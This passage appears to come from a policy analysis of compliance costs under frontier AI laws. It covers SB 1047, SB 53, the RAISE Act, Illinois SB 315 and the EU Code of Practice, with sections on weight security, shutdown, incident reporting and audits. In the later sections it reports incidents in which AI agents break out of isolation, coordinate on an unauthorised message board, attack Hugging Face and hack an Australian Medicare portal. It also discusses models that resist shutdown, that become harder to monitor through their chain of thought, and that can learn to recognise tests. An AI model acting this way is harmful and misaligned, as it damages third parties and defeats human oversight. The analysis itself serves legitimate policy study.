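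The comparison with a word processor is weak because SB 1047 covered only harm that a model caused or materially enabled, and a word processor adds almost nothing to a criminal's ability to write a ransom note. The sponsors expected judges to ask whether the wrongdoer could have done the same harm without the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors, told GovTech that a company that imposes a severe risk on the public "without good justification" should take responsibility for the consequences.

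The sponsors replied that developers would not have to shut down copies outside their control. This was correct, but it did not address the safeguard duty, which covered those copies too. Wiener's assurance that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing" was also true of open models in general, but for a model that was dangerous without its safeguards, the bar on release could have had much the same effect as a ban.

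### Would durable safeguards have answered the objection?

If a developer could have made its model permanently unable to help with any critical harm for 1% of the training cost, Meta could not have called the obligations unrealistic. The developer could also have published a model it would otherwise have had to keep private. Some opponents were interested in such safeguards. For example, EleutherAI signed the joint letter in August 2024, and a year later its researchers published *Deep Ignorance* with colleagues from AISI.

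Existing methods are far from that. By late 2026, an open-weight developer could have used them to make a good case, at little cost, that it had taken reasonable care over biological weapons. They would have been cheap enough for a court to expect other developers to use them too. But a developer couldn't have shown that its model would resist a determined group with a few thousand dollars and the right data, and it would have had much less to offer against cyberattacks.

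Even with better methods, developers of open and closed models would still differ in their exposure to liability. The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation complaining that open-source developers would assume "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training". A developer whose yearly review found a weakness in the third year could repair the model on its own servers, but not the copies that other people had downloaded. A safeguard for open weights therefore has to withstand attacks invented after the developer publishes the weights.

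House Science Committee Democrats told the Speaker of the California Assembly that the necessary technical solutions were "significantly underdeveloped", which better research could change. They also raised an objection unrelated to safeguards, arguing that people would release dangerous derivatives in other states and that Californians could still obtain them. Only a law that applied beyond California could prevent this.

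### Open weights in the later laws

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act require a large developer that releases an open-weight model to publish the same framework and release report as for a closed one. Neither law gives the developer any duty over changes that others later make to the model, unless its own framework promises something about them. Tamper-resistant safeguards would therefore reduce its compliance costs very little.

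The EU rules are closer to SB 1047. The AI Act excuses open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk, and Article 55 applies to systemic-risk models whether or not their weights are public. Testers who follow the Code of Practice have to match what attackers could do, which for an open-weight model includes fine-tuning. A safeguard that survives such attacks could therefore allow an open release that the Code would otherwise rule out.

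The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set a simpler test for when responsibility passes to someone else. A company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties for the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^25, close to the threshold in SB 1047. The European test has no cost condition, so it avoids the gap that SB 1047 left for cheap fine-tuning.

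## Cybersecurity and the ability to shut a model down

Someone who steals a model's weights can do whatever people do with an open-weight model, including fine-tuning away its refusals, and the developer cannot shut down the stolen copy. SB 1047 therefore required developers, before training a model, to protect it against theft and be able to shut it down. Strong security is expensive, partly because some of the necessary hardware is still immature. Developers can set up the ability to stop their own machines at little cost, although using it can be very expensive.

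### How much security each law requires

SB 1047 required "reasonable" administrative, technical and physical protections to prevent unauthorised access to the model, misuse of it and unsafe modification. The protections had to be "appropriate in light of the risks" of the model, explicitly including risks from "advanced persistent threats". These are adversaries, such as state intelligence agencies, with sophisticated skills and significant resources who can combine hacking, physical intrusion and deception.

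The bill's text didn't make clear whether a developer had to keep out an intelligence agency. The word "reasonable" suggests that the bill didn't require the impossible. But if a stolen model could help someone kill thousands of people, protection that stops only ordinary criminals doesn't seem appropriate to the risk.

The EU's AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, which is just as vague. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a developer makes this more specific by writing a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects, and it must reflect the model's current and expected capabilities. The developer then uses the security measures listed in the Code, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives.

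Developers who follow the Code can also add protections in stages as a model becomes more capable. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model, since a thief could download the open-weight model instead. Each powerful open-weight release therefore exempts some weaker closed models.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers only to describe how they secure unreleased model weights and to follow that description, even if the measures it describes are modest.

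### RAND's five security levels

People in the industry usually discuss the security of model weights using a scale from the research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
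|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary cloud security, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
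| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, special hardware for every outside connection, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely disconnected network except for production use, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Because the layers are independent, an attacker who gets through one still has to defeat the others. RAND also warns that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a company with excellent network security may still lose its model weights if an employee copies them onto a hard drive.

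The Code's minimum Security Goal, which covers insiders and attackers who don't work for a state, is close to SL3. The Code also lists some measures that RAND places at SL4, such as testing the integrity of employees. SB 1047's reference to advanced persistent threats points towards SL4 or SL5, at least for the most dangerous models.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND did not intend the levels as a legal standard. If a court had used them to interpret SB 1047, each side could have found an expert to support its view of what an intelligence agency can do.

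### Levels that need better technology

SL1, SL2 and most of SL3 use methods that companies can already buy or copy. SL4 is harder because it relies on confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data while a program is using it, so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement for weight security. They expected it to be feasible soon, but it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

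*Security Architecture*, a technical text on SL5, says current chips still have gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory and check what code they run. Suppliers of confidential computing also don't claim to protect against physical attacks, which matters if a foreign government can bribe a technician in the data centre.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible. It believed that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Much of the missing work was engineering, since RAND had left out measures that needed novel research. It recommended developing a version of the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses a secret key without revealing it, for AI models.

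Two years later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed a design for SL5 data centres that developers could build with proven technology. The data centres would run finished models for users. They would be divided into strictly separated parts, with one-way data links and mathematical proofs that critical components work as intended.

This is a big change from "impossible", but only for a narrow use. The data centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that changes its software every week and serves millions of people over the internet would find those limits hard to accept. The design also covers running models but not training them, and RAND was still calling for detailed designs and prototypes.

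### What developers would spend anyway

Developers had commercial reasons to protect their weights long before these laws. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief could therefore use the model for little more than the cost of running it, without paying to train it. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that OpenAI already gave outsiders access to its best models only through an online interface, to keep control of the weights.

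Developers' security may still have been poor. In *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. That practice alone would fall short of SL2. The speaker expected developers to move the weights into data centres, but could give only a personal estimate of developers' current security because nobody had stated it publicly. Under the Code, developers must tell the AI Office how far their security matches guidance such as RAND's, so the regulator may know much more than the public.

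Self-interest also leads a company to guard only against its own losses. After a theft, the company still has its copy of the model, and a foreign intelligence service may not want to compete for its customers. If the thief uses the model to attack a power grid, most of the damage falls on other people. In a separate report on government's role in AI security, RAND cites competitive pressure as a reason to doubt that self-regulation is adequate, but also warns that overly strict rules could limit innovation.

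As with testing, a law's cost includes only the security the developer would not have chosen anyway. Suppose SL3 costs a developer $60 million a year and SL4 costs $200 million. These figures are hypothetical, but RAND expects cost and effort to rise significantly with each level. If the developer would have chosen SL3 without a law, a law requiring SL3 adds only paperwork, while one requiring SL4 adds $140 million a year.

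If better hardware reduced the price of SL4 to $120 million, the developer's total security bill would fall by 40%, but the cost added by the law would fall from $140 million to $60 million, or 57%. The added cost would fall by a larger share because developers already pay for the mature measures, and the law mainly adds the immature ones.

### Which security costs research can lower

Much of the burden of SL4 and SL5 is slower work. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience far more than the lower levels do, and its experts disagreed most about measures with these effects. Some thought at most a few dozen people should be authorised to access the weights, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

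If researchers can run experiments through an interface that doesn't let them copy a model's weights, far fewer people need full access. RAND thinks such interfaces can significantly reduce the conflict between security and productivity.

Another technique is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, which slows theft because the weights are so large. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, points out that frontier models occupy terabytes, so nobody can memorise one or read it out over the phone. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte per second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy it, even using the whole connection.

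RAND's experts also disagreed strongly about this method. Some considered it extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Part of the difficulty is that a popular service sends out a lot of data. At 100 megabytes per second, the same 2 terabytes would take less than six hours to send. A developer might avoid this by setting a low limit for each machine, but it would have to make sure a thief couldn't use many machines at once.

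Other costs would hardly change with better research. Developers would still need guards, background checks, a security team on duty at all hours, and people to search the premises for hidden devices. They also have to commit to buildings early, so a cheaper design that arrives after construction would save them little. RAND expects SL4 to require changes to how companies set up data centres, and some SL5 measures could take years to put in place.

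Agreed standards could reduce the legal uncertainty. IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres, and recommended developing one in phases. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined the gaps in existing standards. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). The agenda for a NIST workshop that month (NIST, 2026) listed talks on an SL3 standard from RAND, a set of SL5 requirements, and a framework from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards.

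SB 1047 told developers to consider guidance from bodies like NIST, so if an SL3 standard had been finished, developers could have shown the attorney general that they met it. Developers that fell short could no longer have relied much on the defence that they didn't know what was expected.

### What a full shutdown would have covered

SB 1047 defined a "full shutdown" as stopping all of the following:

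- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model controlled by a developer;
- all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer.

The developer had to be able to do this "promptly", but the bill set no deadline. The developer could decide when a shutdown would be necessary, but had to describe those conditions in its safety and security protocol and follow that protocol. Before shutting a model down, it also had to consider whether this would disrupt critical infrastructure.

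The definition excluded copies that other people had downloaded or stolen, as long as the developer didn't control them. Because the bill did not define "controlled", it was less clear whether the definition covered copies that a cloud company ran on its own servers under a contract with the developer. A cautious developer would therefore have wanted a contractual right to have those copies stopped quickly.

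Companies that operate large computing clusters had a separate duty to be able to promptly shut down any resources that a customer was using to train or operate models under the customer's control. The duty applied when the customer used enough computing to train a covered model. A cluster counted as large if its machines had fast connections and could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a customer would reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

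An operator could have shut down some models that the original developer could not, such as a stolen model that a thief was fine-tuning on a huge rented cluster. But running a model takes much less computing than training one, so a thief who only wanted to use the model could have stayed well below the threshold.

### The "kill switch" objection

Andreessen Horowitz called the shutdown duty an excessive burden in its August 2024 letter to Wiener and made three arguments against the duty itself.

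First, the firm claimed that developers would have to be able to shut down covered models they did not control. Wiener had denied this, but the firm pointed out that the draft's definition limited only derivatives, not covered models, to those under the developer's control. The final text limits both, so this argument no longer applies to the bill that Newsom vetoed.

Second, the firm argued that every new model would need a kill switch, because a developer can't know before training whether its model will be covered. This is mostly wrong. The thresholds depended on computing power and cost, which a company has to plan before it rents or builds a cluster for a $100 million training run. Only a developer planning a run close to the thresholds would have been unsure, and it could have added a shutdown procedure at very little cost.

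Third, it compared kill switches to backdoors in encryption, which criminals can exploit as easily as governments. The comparison would fit better if the bill had required special code inside each model. A developer can stop a model by stopping the machines that run it, which its administrators must be able to do anyway for repairs and updates. An encryption backdoor also exposes secrets, whereas misusing a shutdown system causes an outage. Still, a single control that stops every copy at once is an attractive target for anyone who wants to disrupt the businesses that use the model, so the developer would have to guard it carefully.

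The firm raised a more serious concern elsewhere in the letter, that start-ups building products on a covered model might suddenly lose access if the attorney general had it shut down. The draft it criticised mentioned orders to fully shut down or delete a model. The final text refers only to "injunctive or declaratory relief", but a court could still have used an injunction to stop a model. A start-up with no substitute ready could lose all its customers through no fault of its own.

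### When the model is the problem

The legal duty concerns machines that the developer controls. If an operator can cut power to those machines, the model can't keep running on them, whatever it has learned to do. Research on models that resist shutdown addresses a different problem, which is that a model with access to a computer might disable the program meant to stop it, persuade an employee to wait, or copy its weights to a machine elsewhere. This research aims to build models that don't do these things, or to catch them in time when they do.

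Better safety techniques would make a shutdown easier to carry out and less often necessary, but they would do little to reduce the cost of installing the switch, which is already low. Cybersecurity and shutdown overlap only when a copy of the model has escaped, because a developer could then stop every machine it owns and the copy would still be running elsewhere.

The Code's security rules class models that might steal their own weights or sabotage their developer as insider threats. They require developers to run models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can access.

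In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of isolation during a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face from the 11th to the 13th. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the company's technical report.

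A shutdown capability was of little use during the week when OpenAI didn't know it needed to stop anything. OpenAI did much better in September, when its monitoring quickly detected the agent that had reached an outside chatbot, but it still took more than two hours to stop the training run. An agent that sends thousands of messages a minute could do a lot of damage in that time, and it is hard to guess whether a court would call the shutdown "prompt".

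### What it costs to stop

After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its latest models' reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a wider pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to the September incident with the chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI planned to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so at least some of the paused work must have restarted within eight weeks.

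Neither pause was a full shutdown as SB 1047 defined it, which would also have stopped every older model that customers were using. A full shutdown could cost far more. Suppose a developer earns $36.5 billion a year from its models, or $100 million a day, and trains new ones on 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each.

| What the developer stops for two weeks | Direct cost |
|---|---|
| Training only, with the chips left idle | $67 million |
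| All service to customers | $1.4 billion in lost revenue |

The first figure is too high if the developer can use the chips for something else, and too low if the pause lets a competitor release a better model first. The second leaves out customers who never come back, as well as the losses of businesses that depend on the model. A hospital or an electricity company might need a second model on standby, which somebody would have to pay for and test.

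OpenAI's training pause and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra were both voluntary. SB 1047 would have added to OpenAI's costs only if a court or the company's own protocol had forced it to stop.

If a forced shutdown did happen, better techniques could avoid much of its cost. Reliable monitoring might let a developer stop one faulty version of a model or one group of agents while everything else keeps running. With better tests, the developer could also confirm sooner that a repair has worked. In the example above, each day of service restored early would be worth $100 million.

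## Incident reports and outside audits

Incident-reporting laws set deadlines for telling a regulator, but much of the work comes earlier, when the developer searches its records for things that went wrong. A developer has to notice an incident before it can stop or report it, and OpenAI took days to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Better monitoring makes the search cheaper but does little to reduce the cost of reporting. Audits also mix technical and administrative work. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own plan by reading records and interviewing staff, but checking whether its model is safe requires tests that are still unreliable.

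### What counts as an incident, and when to report it

The table compares the reporting deadlines. It includes Illinois's SB 315, whose reporting duty starts in 2028. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) summarises the law.

| Rules | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The developer learns of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief that it happened | 72 hours |
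| SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours |
| SB 315 | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that the incident happened | 72 hours |
| Code of Practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

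California, New York and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

In SB 1047, the California Legislature defined an incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", even if nobody is hurt. This could happen in any of four ways: a model acts without a user's request, somebody steals or leaks the model weights (or they escape), an important control fails, or somebody uses the model without authorisation to cause critical harm.

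SB 53 and the RAISE Act share a much narrower definition of a "critical safety incident", which the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets out:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury;
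- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these covers a near miss. Under SB 53 and RAISE, a developer does not have to report that its model broke into a bank unless the model hurt someone, deceived the developer, or caused more than a billion dollars in losses.

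The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the 72-hour limit as one of the marked differences between New York's law and California's. From January 2027, a developer covered by both laws will have to prepare most reports within 72 hours because the definitions match, so California's longer deadline will help it little.

### Detecting, judging and filing

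A developer can detect incidents by monitoring its models with software, searching old logs, paying outsiders to report faults or reading the news. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers to consider methods like these and to review police reports, social media and incident databases. SB 53 and RAISE require large developers only to describe how they identify incidents and to follow that description. SB 1047 had no separate duty to monitor, but a court might have decided that a developer that never looked at its logs had not taken reasonable care.

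The developer then has to judge whether the event meets the legal definition, which is partly a technical question. If an agent hides a file from its monitor, engineers may have to rerun it many times to learn whether it was deceiving them or had made a mistake. Better tools for explaining a model's behaviour would shorten this work, but lawyers would still have to decide what "materially increased" risk means.

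Filing an incident report is cheap. A report under SB 53 or RAISE must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer can amend it later. The Code requires more. After the initial report, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyze the root cause, including the model's outputs and the factors that led to them. That analysis would become cheaper if researchers understood models better, but the rest of the reporting work is ordinary administration.

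Legislators can reduce duplicate filing without new technology. California and New York allow their state offices to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. In New York, a developer would then only have to send the state a copy of its federal report.

### The Medicare portal breach

A 2026 breach in Australia shows how much time can pass between detection and notification. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

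OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of a public model. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with aggregate figures on health spending, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, following the prime minister's account at the time, but the tabled documents put it a month earlier.

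OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took at most 54 days to detect the breach and at least another 29 to notify the agency.

The next table applies each deadline to the breach as if all four sets of rules had been in force and OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August.

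| Rules | Would the breach count? | Deadline | Days before OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Arguable | 15 August | 26 |
| Code of Practice | Arguable | 17 August | 24 |
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not | 27 August | 14 |
| RAISE Act | Almost certainly not | 15 August | 26 |

The agent had clearly acted on its own in a way that nobody had requested, so the dispute under SB 1047 would have been over whether reading health statistics "demonstrably" increased the risk of mass casualties or a comparable disaster. The attorney general could have argued that an agent that hacked a government website to answer a research question might also hack a power station. Under the Code, a cyberattack can be a serious incident, but a developer could reply that this one wasn't serious, and Services Australia initially classed the impact as low. The breach falls outside SB 53 and RAISE because it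 injured nobody and the published accounts mention no deception of OpenAI.

None of the deadlines would have shortened the 54 days before discovery, because they all start when the developer learns something. The email came 83 days after the breach. If OpenAI had met a 72-hour deadline without detecting the breach sooner, Australia would have waited 57 days. With immediate detection, the wait would have been 29 days if OpenAI had still taken that long to send the email, or three days if it had met the deadline.

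Better techniques could have prevented most of the first delay but little of the second. OpenAI attributed the second to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Some of those 29 days may have been spent on technical investigation that better tools would speed up. But OpenAI could have sent a two-line warning on 12 August, and the reporting rules allow an incomplete first report. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

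The delay mattered because anyone else who found the flaw could have used it until the portal went offline. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff at Services Australia didn't see the message for about 36 hours. They took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach only on the 19th.

Even a report filed on time might not have helped Australia. The rules direct developers to report to authorities in California or New York, or to the AI Office and national authorities in Europe. None contains a general duty to warn the owner of a hacked computer. SB 53 lets California share reports with its own legislature, governor and agencies and with the federal government, but does not list foreign governments. Australia is considering a mandatory reporting scheme for AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told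 the inquiry that it would welcome one.

OpenAI has since adopted a faster schedule. According to press reports that an Australian official quoted in the tabled emails, it will publish incidents that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Counted from 12 August, the deadlines would have been 20 and 28 August.

### The price of monitoring

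OpenAI has given a rare public figure for the cost of detection. It is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records for signs that its models did things nobody intended. The review uses AI models running on about 7,000 dedicated chips. That works out to roughly $3 per chip per hour, so the money probably goes mostly to computing rather than salaries. A hundred days would cost $50 million, twice what Scott Alexander allowed for a developer's yearly testing.

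This is still a small sum for OpenAI. For the hypothetical developer in the shutdown example, which earned $100 million a day, it would be half a percent of revenue. Part of the cost arises because OpenAI is searching records that it did not examine properly at the time. Monitoring an agent while it works avoids that backlog and can be much faster, as the 15-minute alert in September showed.

Cheaper AI models should lower the cost of reading each record, but the amount of work is growing, as it is with testing, because developers are running more agents for longer.

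Monitoring can also get harder, so a technique that was cheap for one model may be inadequate for the next. Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act, and a second model can read it for signs of a forbidden plan. Users often can't see this text, and the Code lists monitoring hidden chains of thought as one method that developers of closed models can use. OpenAI has expanded this kind of monitoring but has also reported that GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor. If a model's written reasoning reveals less about what it will do, the developer has to examine more of its actions or study its internal workings to catch the same misbehaviour.

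Better detection also increases the number of incidents a developer must assess and perhaps report. OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations around the world as a result of its search. For each case, engineers must establish what happened and somebody must deal with the affected organisation. Kwon agreed that the Australian breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email. A developer that monitors its agents badly would not have known there was anything to report, so it would not have faced a deadline.

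A duty to report incidents gives developers a reason to look for them less carefully, and SB 53 and RAISE do little to counter this. The Code handles it better by requiring monitoring as well as reports. Its preamble also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although a plaintiff's lawyer may argue otherwise.

Nobody outside government can yet tell how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and by law it must be anonymous and aggregated. New York's first summary is due a year later.

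### Two kinds of audit

Suppose a developer's safety protocol commits it to running a set of biology tests before every release, and to getting two executives to approve any model that scores above 60%. An auditor who knows no biology can check whether the developer followed this plan by asking for the test records, reading the score and looking for the two signatures.

Finding out whether the model is safe is much harder. The auditor has to decide whether the tests measure the ability to make a weapon, whether 60% is a sensible limit, and whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Specialists disagree on all three questions. Even a large laboratory trial with human participants left it unclear how much AI models help novices.

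Under the Code, developers must review their own frameworks at least every 12 months, and the review separates the same two questions. "Framework adherence" is whether the developer did what it promised, and "framework adequacy" is whether the promises are appropriate for the risks.

A perfect and free safety test would remove most of the cost of an audit of adequacy. It would barely reduce the cost of an audit of adherence, where the developer pays for auditors to read files, interview staff and write a report. AI could automate much of this work, as it could other paperwork. Auditors can check adherence as soon as there is a plan, but to check adequacy they have to wait for better science or accept a lot of guesswork.

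### What the laws and bills require

SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an independent auditor each year from 2026. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and assessed the developer's compliance, its internal controls and the authority of the senior staff responsible. The developer would have published a redacted copy of the report and given the attorney general the full version on request.

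Part of the audit under California's SB 1047 would have been easy, because the bill required a developer's safety protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. But the auditor also had to assess compliance with all the other duties in the same section, including the duty to take reasonable care over safeguards and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An auditor could hardly report on those without judging whether the model was safe. That judgment is harder than checking compliance with a protocol, and auditors would have had to start making it in 2026, before anyone had agreed how to do it.

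An auditor who deliberately or recklessly broke the audit rules could have faced penalties of up to $10 million in total for related violations. Careful auditors would probably have charged more to cover that risk, or filled their reports with caveats.

SB 53 does not require audits. New York's bill did when it was introduced, but an early amendment removed the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final text of the New York State Senate's bill only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. The developer duties in the final Act do not include an audit, although WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer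 first becomes large enough to qualify.

Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. They publish a redacted summary, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the full report. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) describes these as audits of compliance with the developer's safety framework. The audits would therefore mostly check whether a developer follows its framework, and a developer with a weak one could pass.

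TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Whether they would depends on how developers write their frameworks. An auditor can easily check a promise to run a named test, but to check a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor must decide what is appropriate. Developers can avoid most of the problem by making specific promises, though some may then promise only what is easy to check.

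OpenAI endorsed SB 315, including its audit requirement, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), and Anthropic also supported the bill. Two of the companies that will have to pay for the audits evidently consider the cost tolerable.

The Code requires outside testing of models, which addresses the harder question of safety, and outside security reviews where the developer's own expertise is inadequate. If a developer finds no qualified outside evaluators for its model, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, so a shortage of evaluators can make a release harder to justify.

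Two California bills concern auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Only certification under SB 813 would have depended on the science of judging models, but enrolment under AB 1405 could have made any kind of audit more trustworthy.

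### What would make a safety audit cheaper

Prices for these audits are hard to find, partly because the first audits required by an American frontier law are not due until 2028. The number of auditors needed is easier to estimate. In Illinois, the demand for adherence audits depends on the number of large developers, of which there are only a handful, while the demand for safety audits depends on the number of models. Mondaq cites projections that about 30 models will pass the threshold of 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which implies roughly 57 new models a year between those years.

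The Code names four risks that every developer must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If one team needs 20 business days for each risk, it needs 80 days for each model. A team that works 230 days a year could assess nearly three models, so the world would need about 20 specialist teams to assess 57 models in a year. The exemption for similarly safe models would reduce this number, while longer tests and the EU's lower compute threshold would increase it.

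Staffing twenty teams is possible, but few people have the skills. The Code suggests a relevant doctorate or three years' experience, and frontier developers compete to hire the same people. An evaluator also can't depend financially on the company it is judging, which may be hard for a small organisation with only a few possible clients.

Settled standards would make audits cheaper. Once experts agree that a particular test is good enough for a particular risk, an auditor only has to check that the developer ran it properly and that the model passed. A trained generalist can then do work that used to need a virologist, and the developer's lawyers have less to dispute. But standards can become outdated. If models learn to recognise the agreed test, or become dangerous in a way it doesn't measure, an auditor could follow the standard and still certify an unsafe model.

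Secure access would also make it cheaper to protect models during audits. The Code entitles evaluators to adequate access, which may include a model's internal calculations, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. That version would be valuable to a thief, so developers have to guard it while evaluators use it. They can offer access through an online interface, on their own premises or on hardware they supply. The secure enclaves that Steinhardt proposes would save on supervision and might persuade developers to allow deeper inspections, but auditors would still have to work out which analysis to run.

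Some developers have offered to let evaluators work inside their companies. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training and watch how the company handles incidents, so a release need not wait for an outsider to learn about the model from scratch. This is close to the continuing scrutiny of whole companies that METR favours. But embedding would expose more of a developer's secrets than a yearly audit, and evaluators who spend months alongside the staff they are judging may find it harder to stay independent.

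## Written protocols, disclosure and legal exposure

All four sets of rules require developers to document how they manage risk, and better safety techniques do little to reduce the cost of writing, checking and filing these documents. Publishing them can also help competitors and opposing lawyers, and a developer that breaks a published promise may have to pay a penalty.

### The paperwork

The table compares the main administrative duties in three state bills: the California Legislature's final version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act. The entries for SB 53 and RAISE list the duties that apply to large developers.

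| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the protocol or framework | Review it yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | The same, with a published justification for each material change | As SB 53 |
| Redactions | Only if reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information | Describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows | As SB 53 |
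| Records | Keep the protocol, test results and audit reports while the model is publicly available, plus five years | Keep redacted information for five years | As SB 53 |
| Regular statements | A yearly compliance statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior | Summaries of any internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months | As SB 53, plus an ownership disclosure every two years |

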